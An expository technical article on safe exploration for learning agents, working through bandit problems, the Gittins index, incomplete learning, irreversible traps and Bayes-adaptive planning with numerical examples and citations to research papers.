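# Safe exploration for agents that commit early on uncertain beliefs

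## Exploration, commitment and errors that cannot be undone

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unfamiliar environment without doing damage that cannot be repaired. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives results, such as a robot, a trading program, a language model running commands on a computer, or a person. Exploration means taking an action at least partly for what it will reveal. Commitment means acting on current beliefs in a way that ends or limits further learning, or risks much of what the agent has. An agent that starts out ignorant has to do some of both, and either can lead to errors that cannot be undone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in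 an electrical outlet.

### A newcomer looking for lunch

Suppose someone starts a new job and eats lunch out every working day. The canteen is reliably worth 6 points a day to them. Across the road is a café they have never tried, which is either excellent, worth 10 points every day, or dreadful, worth 0. They think there is a 40% chance that it is excellent. That 40% is their prior, the probability they hold before seeing any evidence. The probability they hold afterwards is their posterior. In this case, one lunch at the café is enough to tell them which kind it is. If the cook were less consistent, each lunch would shift the posterior only part of the way. For example, if an excellent café serves a good lunch on 80% of days and a dreadful one on 20%, one good lunch raises the probability that the café is excellent from 40% to about 73%.

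On any single day the café is worth 4 points on average and the canteen 6, so a newcomer who thinks only of today never tries the café. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward that arrives one step later, and a more patient agent has a factor nearer 1. At a factor of 0.9, eating in the canteen for ever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 points. Trying the café once, then staying if lunch was good and returning to the canteen if it wasn't, is worth (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 6)/(1 − 0.9) = 72.4. At a factor of 0.5 the canteen is slightly better, at 12 points to 11.6. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the highest expected discounted reward given the agent's prior, including the value of future learning, whether or not that prior is any good.

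Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark, here a local who already knows the café. A newcomer who tries the café and finds it dreadful loses 6 points once, while a newcomer who never tries an excellent café loses 4 points every day. The second newcomer's regret grows linearly with time. A learning algorithm is usually considered successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

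The general framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. The lunch problem hardly needs states, but they matter when they include something like money, health or battery charge, because today's action then changes the options available tomorrow.

### Three meanings of betting early

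"Betting early" can mean three quite different things, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

Committing early can mean concentrating exploration at the start. The newcomer should try the café in the first week rather than the last, because whatever they learn will be useful for longer. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) proves a general version for agents that choose repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. Its benchmark is a simple policy that samples every action many times and then keeps choosing the one with the best average payoff. The sampling lasts a fixed number of periods and the gain continues, so a patient agent loses very little per period, and an optimal policy does at least as well by the agent's own beliefs. The paper then shows that the optimal policy's loss vanishes as patience grows, whatever the truth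 is, provided the prior does not come too close to ruling possibilities out. Early exploration of this kind is sound partly because no action in the model ever makes another unavailable. The bandit problem, discussed next, is the standard case.

It can also mean ceasing to explore while still uncertain. Fudenberg and He, citing a 1974 result by the economist Michael Rothschild, note that even an optimal policy can settle on an inferior option when the discount factor is fixed. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, work out how this happens to a seller learning how demand responds to price. If true demand at price x is 1 − x and production costs nothing, the best price is 1/2, for a profit of 0.25. A seller who believes that demand is 4/3 − 2x will instead charge 1/3, for a profit of about 0.22. The seller expects to sell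 2/3 at that price and does so on average, so the sales record doesn't contradict the belief.

The seller would discover the error only by charging a different price. A slightly different price costs the seller almost nothing, but it also yields almost no information, and for any discount factor below one, that information is worth too little for the seller to keep experimenting. Under the regularity conditions of Kaji and colleagues, a rational seller knows in advance that the optimal strategy will never reveal the true demand curve. This is consistent with the result on patience, because greater patience can drive the loss towards zero even though some ignorance remains at every fixed level of patience. The bandit case returns to this kind of optimal stopping, and the case of language-model agents covers systems that settle too early.

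The remaining meaning is staking a lot on a belief that rests on little evidence. The size of the stake can do damage by itself. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which a player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so a player who maximises expected wealth should always stake everything. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long game heads and tails come out roughly even, so nearly everyone's wealth shrinks towards zero, while a shrinking fraction of players holds enough to keep the average up. In the paper's simulation, all ten players ended near zero. An agent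 trained on the game with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm staked less than everything and still finished below its starting wealth.

That player knows the odds, but the Kelly bettor, discussed three sections later, has to estimate them from a short record and can stake too much as a result. Some of the language-model agents make the same mistake. The Bayes-adaptive agent has a harder problem because an action it needs to learn about may be fatal, so it can't explore that action without staking everything.

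### The assumption that mistakes are recoverable

In the sum that favoured trying the café, 32.4 of the 72.4 points come from the lunches the newcomer eats back at the canteen if the café is dreadful. Now suppose that the café cooks wild mushrooms, and that a dreadful meal there would be fatal. Even if death scores no worse than zero, trying the café is now worth 40 points, against 60 for the canteen. Being more patient no longer strengthens the case for the café, since it scales both figures alike. With a discount factor of 0.99, the newcomer should try a harmless café even if the chance that it is excellent is only 1.5%. If a dreadful meal would be fatal, that chance must be above 60%, however patient they are.

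An irreversible error is one that no later good performance can make up for. One kind is entering a trap, a state from which the agent can never again reach good reward. Another is ruin, a loss that ends the agent's ability to act or bet. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes such errors away, openly or tacitly.

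| Assumption | What it requires | For the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Something returns the agent to a starting state at intervals | They wake up healthy every morning, whatever they ate |
| Ergodic MDP | Every state is reachable from every other under any policy | No habit, however bad, closes off the canteen for good |
| Communicating MDP | Some policy leads from any state to any other | There is always a way back to the canteen, if they can find it |
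| Bounded loss on shared states | Agent and benchmark face the same situations, and one error costs at most one step's reward | A bad lunch spoils one day and leaves the next untouched |
| Regret from the agent's own state | The benchmark starts wherever the agent has ended up | A poisoned newcomer has only to do as well as anyone could when poisoned |

UCRL2, a learning algorithm for MDPs, has regret of order D·S·√(A·T) after T steps in a communicating environment with S states and A actions. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) tightens the bound for a variant of the algorithm. Both bounds grow with the diameter D, which is the average time the agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states that are furthest apart. Adding one state with no exit makes D infinite, so the bounds no longer guarantee anything.

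A better algorithm does not solve this problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that when the diameter is infinite, no efficient algorithm without prior knowledge can achieve the slow, logarithmic growth of regret familiar from easier problems. Roughly, an agent cannot tell a door that opens once in a million tries from one that never opens. Theorists still restrict their work to communicating processes, as the title of *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) indicates.

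*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the most general statement of the condition. It compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to time t and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected rewards from then on shrinks to zero as t grows. For recoverable environments, and under some mild conditions on discounting, the paper proves sublinear regret for Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Without recoverability, a single trap is enough to make worst-case regret linear.

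Physical systems often violate the condition. A self-driving car, as Plaut and colleagues put it, cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. Small risks also add up when nobody resets the machine. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot choosing between two routes. The short one runs through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, and it earns about 89 points a trip on average. The long one is safe and earns 80. Only 37% of robots that take the short route survive a hundred trips, and from the twenty-third trip onwards the safe route has higher expected total earnings.

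Experiments in simulation support this for robots that learn. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) presents a set of tasks with adjustable irreversibility, in which objects fall off tables, motors burn out, wire stays bent and cloth tears. In one task, a robot arm pushes objects around a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object lost on the floor rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for robots that learned without resets, but stayed at zero for robots with resets. When the task included a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects went over the edge just as often, but the robots lost none of them.

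### The Heaven-or-Hell problem

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a pair of environments in which an agent chooses between two actions it has never tried. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent cannot undo either choice, and the two environments differ only in which action leads to heaven.

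No agent can do well in both environments, because at the moment of choice it has seen nothing that distinguishes them and so must behave identically in each. Suppose it takes the first action with probability p. It then reaches heaven with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. Over T steps, an agent that knew which environment it was in would collect a reward of T. An agent without that knowledge expects at most T/2 in the less favourable environment, and gets nothing there if it does not randomise. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) states the same limit as a bound on regret: if the two arrangements are equally likely, no algorithm has expected regret below T/2, even one that knows everything about the problem except which action is which. More computing power or patience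 would not help, because the only informative evidence arrives after the choice, when the agent can no longer use it.

Adding a third action with a safe reward of 0.6 per step makes the problem less severe but does not remove it. An agent that always takes this action loses 0.4 per step for ever if one of the untried actions is heaven, while an agent that tries one of them may lose 0.6 per step for ever, so regret is linear in both cases. The agent can also rely on the safe action only because it already knows that the action is safe, and the original problem did not include that prior knowledge.

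Hutter suggested counting the wrong turn as a single error rather than as the loss of every later reward, since an agent deserves little blame for a choice made without information. This seems a fairer way than regret to judge the agent's reasoning, but it is close to worthless as a safety guarantee. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success by this measure, because every action there is as good as every other.

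A commenter on the forum post *Musings on Exploration* raises a subtler objection, that whether a problem contains a trap depends on how one divides uncertainty between chance within an environment and ignorance about which environment is real. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B offers even odds. If these probabilities describe chance within a single environment, A is the best action, and an agent that takes it has no regret however things turn out. If they describe ignorance about which of several fixed environments is real, an agent that takes A has a 30% chance of falling into an avoidable trap. The commenter concludes that designers cannot hope for an agent that handles every trap, only for one that does the best it can according to the designers' own beliefs. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the agent's safety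 depend entirely on the prior.

Since no algorithm can solve the bare problem, a designer has to add something to it. One addition is a constraint, such as a cap on the probability of ruin. Shaik and Venkataraman tested a simple relative of this, a "shield" that overrides the robot whenever its estimated chance of getting back falls too low. On a navigation task with a modest hazard the shield cut the share of trapped robots from 0.63 to zero and doubled the success rate, from 0.25 to 0.50. With the largest hazard, a shield with perfect knowledge of what was recoverable kept every robot out of the trap, and not one of them reached the goal. (The unshielded robots did not reach it either.)

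A designer can also change the agent's objective. Later cases cover two examples, planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average and training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. Another option is to change the prior so that the agent is pessimistic about whatever it has not tried. The case on this approach includes a theorem about what happens to agents that try everything. The agent can also get help from a mentor who knows where each action leads. With enough of this help, some regret guarantees hold again, even in environments with traps.

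## The bandit problem and when an optimal agent stops experimenting

In the multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options whose payoffs it does not fully know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, and the options are called arms. Pulling an arm yields a reward and some information about that arm, and leaves the other arms unchanged. The newcomer's choice between the canteen and the café is a bandit problem with two arms, one of them already familiar.

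*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's recollection that the bandit problem absorbed so much Allied effort during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany, as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". The problem is hard because the value of trying one arm seems to depend on everything the agent believes about the others, since it will fall back on them. In 1974 Gittins and Jones solved the version with discounting by showing that the agent can value each arm separately.

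### The Gittins index

The Gittins index of an arm is the sure payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and playing the arm at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment at any later time. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give the equivalent formula, in which γ is the discount factor and r(t) the reward at step t:

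index = the maximum, over all rules for when to stop, of E[sum of γ^t · r(t) until stopping] / E[sum of γ^t until stopping]

The denominator is a discounted count of steps, so the index is the highest average reward per step that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to quit.

Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, computes the index for an arm whose payoffs are known to be 1, 10, 1, 1 and then 0. With a discount factor of 1/2, stopping after one step gives a discounted average of 1. Stopping after two gives (1 + 5)/(1 + 1/2) = 4, and continuing longer lowers the average, so the index is 4. The option to quit is worth more when the payoffs are uncertain, because the agent can keep an arm that turns out well and drop one that turns out badly. This raises the index above the arm's expected payoff.

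The standard example is a Bernoulli arm, which pays 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. If the agent starts by thinking every probability equally likely, then after s successes and f failures it expects (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) from the next pull. The table gives the Gittins index for a few combinations of s and f. The values for a discount factor of 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 table, which the glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces. Those for 0.99 come from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

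| Record of the arm | Expected payoff | Index at γ = 0.75 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.50 | 0.621 | 0.870 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.576 | 0.784 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.50 | 0.555 | 0.731 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.60 | 0.661 | 0.827 |

An agent that cared only about the present would value the untried arm at 0.5. The bonus for uncertainty is 0.12 at a discount factor of 0.75 and 0.37 at 0.99, and it shrinks as evidence comes in, even if the expected payoff stays the same. The bottom row shows how this affects the choice between an arm that has paid out twice in three pulls and an untried one. The less patient agent chooses the familiar arm (0.661 against 0.621), while the more patient agent chooses the untried one (0.870 against 0.827).

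The results are cleaner for arms with normally distributed rewards. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls as the variance of the prior rises. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, as the agent becomes more patient, the index approaches the γ-quantile of its beliefs about the arm's mean, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the agent is 99% sure that the mean does not exceed this quantile. A patient optimal agent therefore values an arm at roughly the highest mean it could plausibly have, as "upper confidence bound" algorithms do.

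### Why the highest index is the right choice

By Gittins's theorem, an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always playing the arm with the highest index. Singla's proof uses an imaginary casino that charges for every pull. The casino first sets each arm's charge equal to its index, which is the highest charge at which the player can still break even. If poor results push the arm's index below the charge, the casino lowers the charge to match, and it never raises a charge.

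On these terms no strategy makes a profit on average, so any strategy's expected discounted reward is at most its expected discounted charges. A player breaks even only by never leaving an arm while its index is above its current charge. The index strategy breaks even because it leaves an arm only when that arm's index has dropped to a new low.

The index strategy also pays the largest possible discounted total of charges. Each arm has its own sequence of charges, which never rise, and an arm changes only when it is played, so strategies differ only in how they interleave the same sequences. The index strategy takes the charges from highest to lowest, which maximizes the total because discounting gives earlier charges more weight. Its reward equals this total, while any other strategy's reward is at most the total that strategy pays, which is no larger, so the index strategy is optimal.

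The index takes far less computation than the conventional method. For three Bernoulli arms and a horizon of 100 steps, the formulas in Villar and colleagues give about 1.1 billion calculations for the conventional method and 4,851 for the index. However, the theorem requires that the arms are independent, that an arm stays frozen while the agent plays another, and that the discount factor is constant. Lattimore (2015) notes in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that without such discounting the index strategy is in general no longer Bayes-optimal. It is still a good rule of thumb, and Lattimore proves that its regret grows only logarithmically over a fixed number of undiscounted rounds with normal rewards.

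### An arm that is either good or bad

A two-armed bandit shows when an optimal agent stops experimenting. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.1 on every step. The risky arm is good with probability 0.5. If it is good, it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 on each step, and otherwise it never gives a reward. One success proves that the risky arm is good, and each failure before then makes this less likely.

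Let p be the agent's current probability that the risky arm is good. It can switch to the safe arm now, or try the risky arm once more and switch only if it fails. The extra trial brings in 0.2p on average and costs the 0.1 that the safe arm would have paid. With probability 0.2p it succeeds, and from the next step onwards the agent earns 0.2 per step instead of 0.1. That improvement is worth γ(0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − γ) today. The trial is therefore worthwhile as long as

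p · 0.2 · [1 + γ(0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − γ)] ≥ 0.1

The agent needs to look only one trial ahead. Suppose a single trial is not worth making at the current p. A plan to make several trials would have to end with one at an even lower p, which is worth less. The agent would therefore do better to drop the last trial, then the one before it, until none remained.

At γ = 0.9, the condition becomes p ≥ 0.263. After n failures in a row, p is 0.8^n/(0.8^n + 1), which is 0.291 after four failures and 0.247 after five, so the agent quits after the fifth. A good arm fails five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. The last two columns of the table show the agent's discounted average regret per step, compared with someone who knew from the start which kind of arm it was.

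| Discount factor | Lowest p worth a trial | Quits after | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Regret if the arm is good | Regret if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 5 failures | 33% | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 14 failures | 4.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 24 failures | 0.5% | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

The index gives the same answer. It is the payment from the safe arm that would make the agent indifferent between the two arms. The untried risky arm has an expected payoff of 0.1, but its index is 0.147 when γ = 0.9 and 0.191 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the index is still 0.107 after four failures and falls to 0.096 after the fifth, just below the safe arm's actual payment of 0.1.

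Quitting is final because the safe arm reveals nothing about the risky one, so p stays at 0.247 and the agent never acquires a reason to go back. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the general rule for one uncertain option and one sure payoff, which is to experiment while the index is above the sure payoff and otherwise to avoid the uncertain option. Under this rule, the errors that persist are pessimistic ones, because an agent that underrates a good arm stops pulling it and never discovers the mistake, whereas an agent that overrates a bad arm keeps pulling it and finds out. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, find the same asymmetry in a model they apply to students deciding whether to work hard at school. Students for whom effort is not worthwhile all eventually give up, which is right for them, but some of those for whom it would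 be worthwhile also give up after a run of bad luck.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call this incomplete learning, and the idea goes back to Rothschild's 1974 result about a seller testing prices. In the good-or-bad example, learning stops after a run of failures. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that it can also fade out gradually. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, describe the set-up. A shop quotes each customer a price, and the customer either buys one unit or leaves. The owner knows that demand follows one of two straight lines, but not which. The lines cross at a price between their two best prices. At that price, a sale is equally likely under either line, so the owner learns nothing about which line is correct from whether the customer buys.

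Suppose, for illustration, that a customer buys at price x with probability 1.2 − x on one line and 0.85 − 0.5x on the other. The best prices are 0.60 and 0.85 respectively, and at 0.70 the probability of a sale is one half on both lines. An owner who cares only about today's revenue and gives the first line a probability of 3/7 charges exactly 0.70, so the sales can't show which line is correct.

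An owner whose belief starts near 3/7 can also end up there. Each sale increases the belief's distance from 3/7 by about 6%, and each customer who leaves without buying reduces it by about 6%. One of each multiplies the distance by 1.06 × 0.94 = 0.9964, so the distance tends to shrink, for the same reason that wealth shrank in the coin game. As the belief gets closer to 3/7, the price becomes less informative. Loertscher and McLennan prove that traps of this kind persist when the owner gives the future a small positive weight. They also note that a nearly uninformative action is generally a poor choice when the discount factor is near one. A patient enough owner therefore escapes, which makes this trap weaker than the one Kaji and colleagues found for a seller at every discount factor below one.

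Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, trace incomplete learning in a general bandit model to the discounting of future rewards. If this dependence on discounting is overlooked, the results sound more pessimistic about rational learning than they are. In the good-or-bad example, making the agent's horizon ten times longer makes it roughly a tenth as likely to abandon a good arm. An agent that does not discount at all, and wants its average regret to vanish whatever the truth is, has to keep sampling every arm forever, as Villar and colleagues note. Jacko describes this as a difference between schools. The tradition that began with Herbert Robbins puts identifying the better arm first, while in Gittins's tradition the value of that knowledge depends on the discount factor.

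Even with discounting, incomplete learning is not inevitable. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that an optimal agent's beliefs always converge, but whether they converge to the truth depends on the problem. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proves that for any tolerance, however small, an agent can follow a policy within that tolerance of the optimum and still learn everything the data could reveal. A designer who wants the agent to end up with true beliefs can therefore require this with an arbitrarily small loss of expected reward, for instance by having an agent that has given up on the risky arm return to it at longer and longer intervals.

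### What patience guarantees

The regret figures for the good-or-bad arm fall towards zero in both columns as the agent becomes more patient. Fudenberg and He ask when this happens uniformly, meaning that a single bound holds for every possible truth. Comparing the optimal policy with one that samples every action first shows only that regret vanishes on average over the prior. Losses can still be large at truths to which the prior gives little weight. Those losses matter if the truth responds to the agent's patience, as when a seller chooses a product's quality knowing how long buyers will keep experimenting with it.

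The theorem holds for priors whose density lies between two positive constant multiples of a reference density. The reference is a Dirichlet distribution for each arm, independent across arms. It describes an agent that starts as if it had already seen a certain number of each outcome, and the uniform prior is the simplest case. The agent's beliefs about different arms can still be correlated. For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the density 1 + ρ(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) qualifies for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, because it stays between 1 − |ρ| and 1 + |ρ| times the uniform density. A prior with an atom, meaning a positive probability on a single point, does not qualify.

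The agent in the good-or-bad example has a prior with only two atoms, success rates of 0 and 0.2. It does well when either rate is correct. But if the real rate is 0.05, half the safe arm's reward, a single success convinces the agent that the rate is 0.2, and it plays the risky arm forever. The chance of this increases with the agent's patience, from 23% at a discount factor of 0.9 to 51% at 0.99 and 71% at 0.999.

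Fudenberg and He produced the two-part proof with the language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The first part works out how much the simple policy loses over the agent's effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), if it samples every action m times. The sampling itself causes a loss of order m. The resulting averages are off by about 1/√m, which adds a loss of about H/√m over the rest of the horizon. Setting m near H^(2/3) balances the two losses, for a total of order H^(2/3), or H^(−1/3) per step. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, that means 100 trials of each action and, ignoring constants, a loss of about 0.1 per step. The optimal policy can do no worse than this by the agent's own beliefs, at any point in its life.

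The second part connects the agent's beliefs to the truth. Under the condition on the prior, the posterior with high probability always keeps at least a fixed share of its weight close to the truth. An action that is in fact clearly inferior is also inferior under that share of the agent's beliefs. If the agent took such actions often, its own expected loss would be large, which the first part rules out.

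The agent may still misjudge how likely its future observations are. The proof limits this error by dividing time into stretches of at most H steps and ending a stretch early whenever the count of some outcome has roughly doubled. The resulting bound on the share of clearly inferior choices shrinks like H^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. Even without that factor, a horizon a million times longer would improve the bound only tenfold. Fudenberg and He think sharper rates are probably attainable.

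### A prior that keeps the agent on the worse arm

The condition on the prior cannot be dropped. Fudenberg and He give an example with two arms, A and B, that can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent is 90% sure that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0. It spreads the other 10% evenly over every possible combination of payoff distributions, so it rules nothing out. In fact, A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. An optimal agent with this prior plays A forever, at every discount factor, and earns 1/2 less on every step than it would from B.

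The agent stays with A because it expects to lose little by waiting. If its main hypothesis is false, A will almost certainly yield something other than 1/2 before long, and the agent can try B then. If the main hypothesis is true, waiting saves the half point that a pull of B would waste. The agent gives this a 90% probability, so the expected saving is 0.45. If the hypothesis is false, the signal from A takes two steps to arrive on average, and each step of delay loses at most one point, so the expected loss is at most 10% of two, or 0.2. Waiting is therefore better than trying B at once. In the actual world the signal never comes, and each further reward of 1/2 strengthens the main hypothesis, which rises from 90% to 96% after one pull of A and to 99.8% after ten.

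The example still works if the truth is only close to the exact case to which the prior gave no weight. If A departs from 1/2 very rarely, say once in a million steps, an agent with a horizon of a million steps or fewer still spends most of its effective life waiting. The example does require the agent to believe that the arms are linked. If it thought them independent, it would learn nothing about B from A's payments and would have nothing to wait for.

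Ordinary pessimism is much easier to overcome. Fudenberg and He also describe commuters who choose between a familiar road with an average delay of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one on which they expect a delay of 0.75. Their prior does satisfy the condition. Below a discount factor of 1/3, nobody ever tries the unfamiliar road, even if it is always clear. Above about 0.995, every newcomer tries it. It is still unknown whether regret vanishes uniformly for every correlated prior that has a density and rules nothing out.

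### A bad arm only costs time

In all of these cases, the worst an arm can do is give low rewards while the agent plays it. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that tries a bad risky arm gives up 14 rewards of 0.1, or 1.4 points, and can still return to the safe arm afterwards. Chakravorty and Mahajan connect the simplicity of the solution to this reversibility. Playing the arm with the highest index works because the other arms do not change while it is played, so no decision is irrevocable.

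Fryer and Harms slightly relax the assumption that an arm stays the same while it is neglected. In their model, a student who stops working falls further behind, so the neglected arm gets worse. They prove that an index still describes the best strategy, but a student who has given up moves steadily further from the point where trying again would make sense.

Clinical trials are the textbook application of bandits, but the model leaves out the irreversibility of a patient's death. It treats the trial as the agent, so a death counts as one failure and the trial continues with the next patient. When the agent's own survival is at stake, as in the Bayes-adaptive case that follows, the argument for patience fails at its first step, because the simple policy that tries every action m times would include the fatal one.

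## A Bayes-adaptive agent facing an action that may be fatal

The Gittins index works because each arm stays unchanged while the agent plays another. If an action can change what the agent is able to do next, or leave it unable to do anything, the agent generally cannot value its options one by one. It has to plan over everything it might do and come to believe.

### Beliefs as part of the state

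The standard model for this problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), an MDP whose state combines the physical situation s with the agent's belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. The agent does not know how the environment works, but it knows how any observation would change its beliefs, because it updates them by Bayes' rule. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (Godara, Aléman and Yu, 2024) points out that the agent can use this knowledge in place of knowledge of the environment, though the set of states becomes much larger.

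Since nothing about this larger MDP is unknown, its values obey the usual recursive equation, named after Richard Bellman. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) it has this form:

V(s, b) = the maximum, over actions a, of [ R(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

The agent collects the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The probability P of each s′ is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by b. After observing s′, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from b to b′. Because V depends on b′, the plan accounts for what the agent would learn from each action.

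The Bayes-adaptive approach originated in control engineering. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to A. A. Feldbaum's work around 1960 on "dual control", in which a controller has to steer a system and learn about it at the same time. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba had a similar idea in 1959, and J. J. Martin published a book on the approach in 1967. The usual reference for the modern version is Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*.

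The equation does not distinguish exploratory actions from others. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) note in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that "explore" and "exploit" are only an observer's interpretation of actions whose consequences vary in certainty. The agent gets no curiosity bonus and values information only for the reward that better choices will bring later. Even if an action would teach it a great deal, that information has no value if the action leaves the agent unable to use it.

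### An untried lever

An agent has a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. It can also pull a lever that nobody has tried. With probability 0.9, the lever gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. With probability 0.1, it is a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't return to the safe option.

Let q be the probability of a trap. Staying with the safe option reveals nothing about the lever, so q never changes while the agent waits. That leaves two plans worth comparing:

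- stay for ever: 0.5/(1 − γ)
- pull now: (1 − q)/(1 − γ)

Pulling later only swaps some steps worth 0.9 on average for steps worth 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two plans are worth 50 and 90 points, and the agent pulls at once. An agent that knew which kind of lever it faced would expect 95, so the average regret is 5 points, made up of nothing in nine cases out of ten and 50 points in the tenth. (A later case gives the same lever to an agent that plans for its worst outcomes.)

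As with the fatal café, making the agent more patient scales both values by the same factor, so the agent pulls whenever the probability of a trap is below 0.5. It accepts a 49% chance of losing everything whether it cares about the next two steps or the next million.

### Looking before pulling

Now let the agent inspect the lever first. The inspection takes n steps, during which the safe option still pays, and it reveals the truth. The agent then pulls a good lever and leaves a trap alone, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 per step on average. Including the wait, the plan is worth

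(0.5 + 0.45 · γ^n)/(1 − γ)

This is at least 0.9/(1 − γ) as long as γ^n ≥ 8/9. The agent will therefore inspect if n is at most 11 at a discount factor of 0.99, or at most 117 at 0.999. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of a state in a BAMDP into the value of the agent's situation if it had learned nothing and the value its knowledge adds. At 0.99, the situation is worth 90 points and the knowledge adds 5. An eleven-step inspection uses up nearly all of those 5 points, and a twelve-step inspection loses more than it gains.

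For other values of q below one half, the condition is γ^n ≥ 1 − q/(1 − q). The table gives the longest inspection worth making.

| Probability of a trap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1 step | 10 steps |
| 10% | 1 step | 11 steps | 117 steps |
| 30% | 5 steps | 55 steps | 559 steps |
| Above 50% | any length | any length | any length |

In the bottom row, the agent would not have pulled without inspecting, so it loses nothing by inspecting. In the other rows, patience makes a large difference because the delay happens once, while the trap reduces reward on every later step. A more patient agent therefore gives the trap more weight relative to the delay. Patience makes this agent cautious only if it can get information safely.

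The inspection also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If it gives the right answer only 80% of the time, a warning raises the agent's probability of a trap from 10% to about 31%. The agent would still pull the lever, so it has no reason to inspect. A warning changes the decision only when the accuracy exceeds 90%. At 95%, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will spend up to 6 steps inspecting, and its chance of ending up in the trap falls from 10% to 0.5%.

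*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent whose plan has gone wrong and which can use resources to measure the damage. Measuring is useful only if the agent thinks the damage could be above or below the threshold at which the best response changes. If it is sure that the damage is severe, it should make a new plan without measuring. Godara and colleagues extend the principle to thinking. When computation uses resources, an optimal agent thinks further only if doing so might change what it does.

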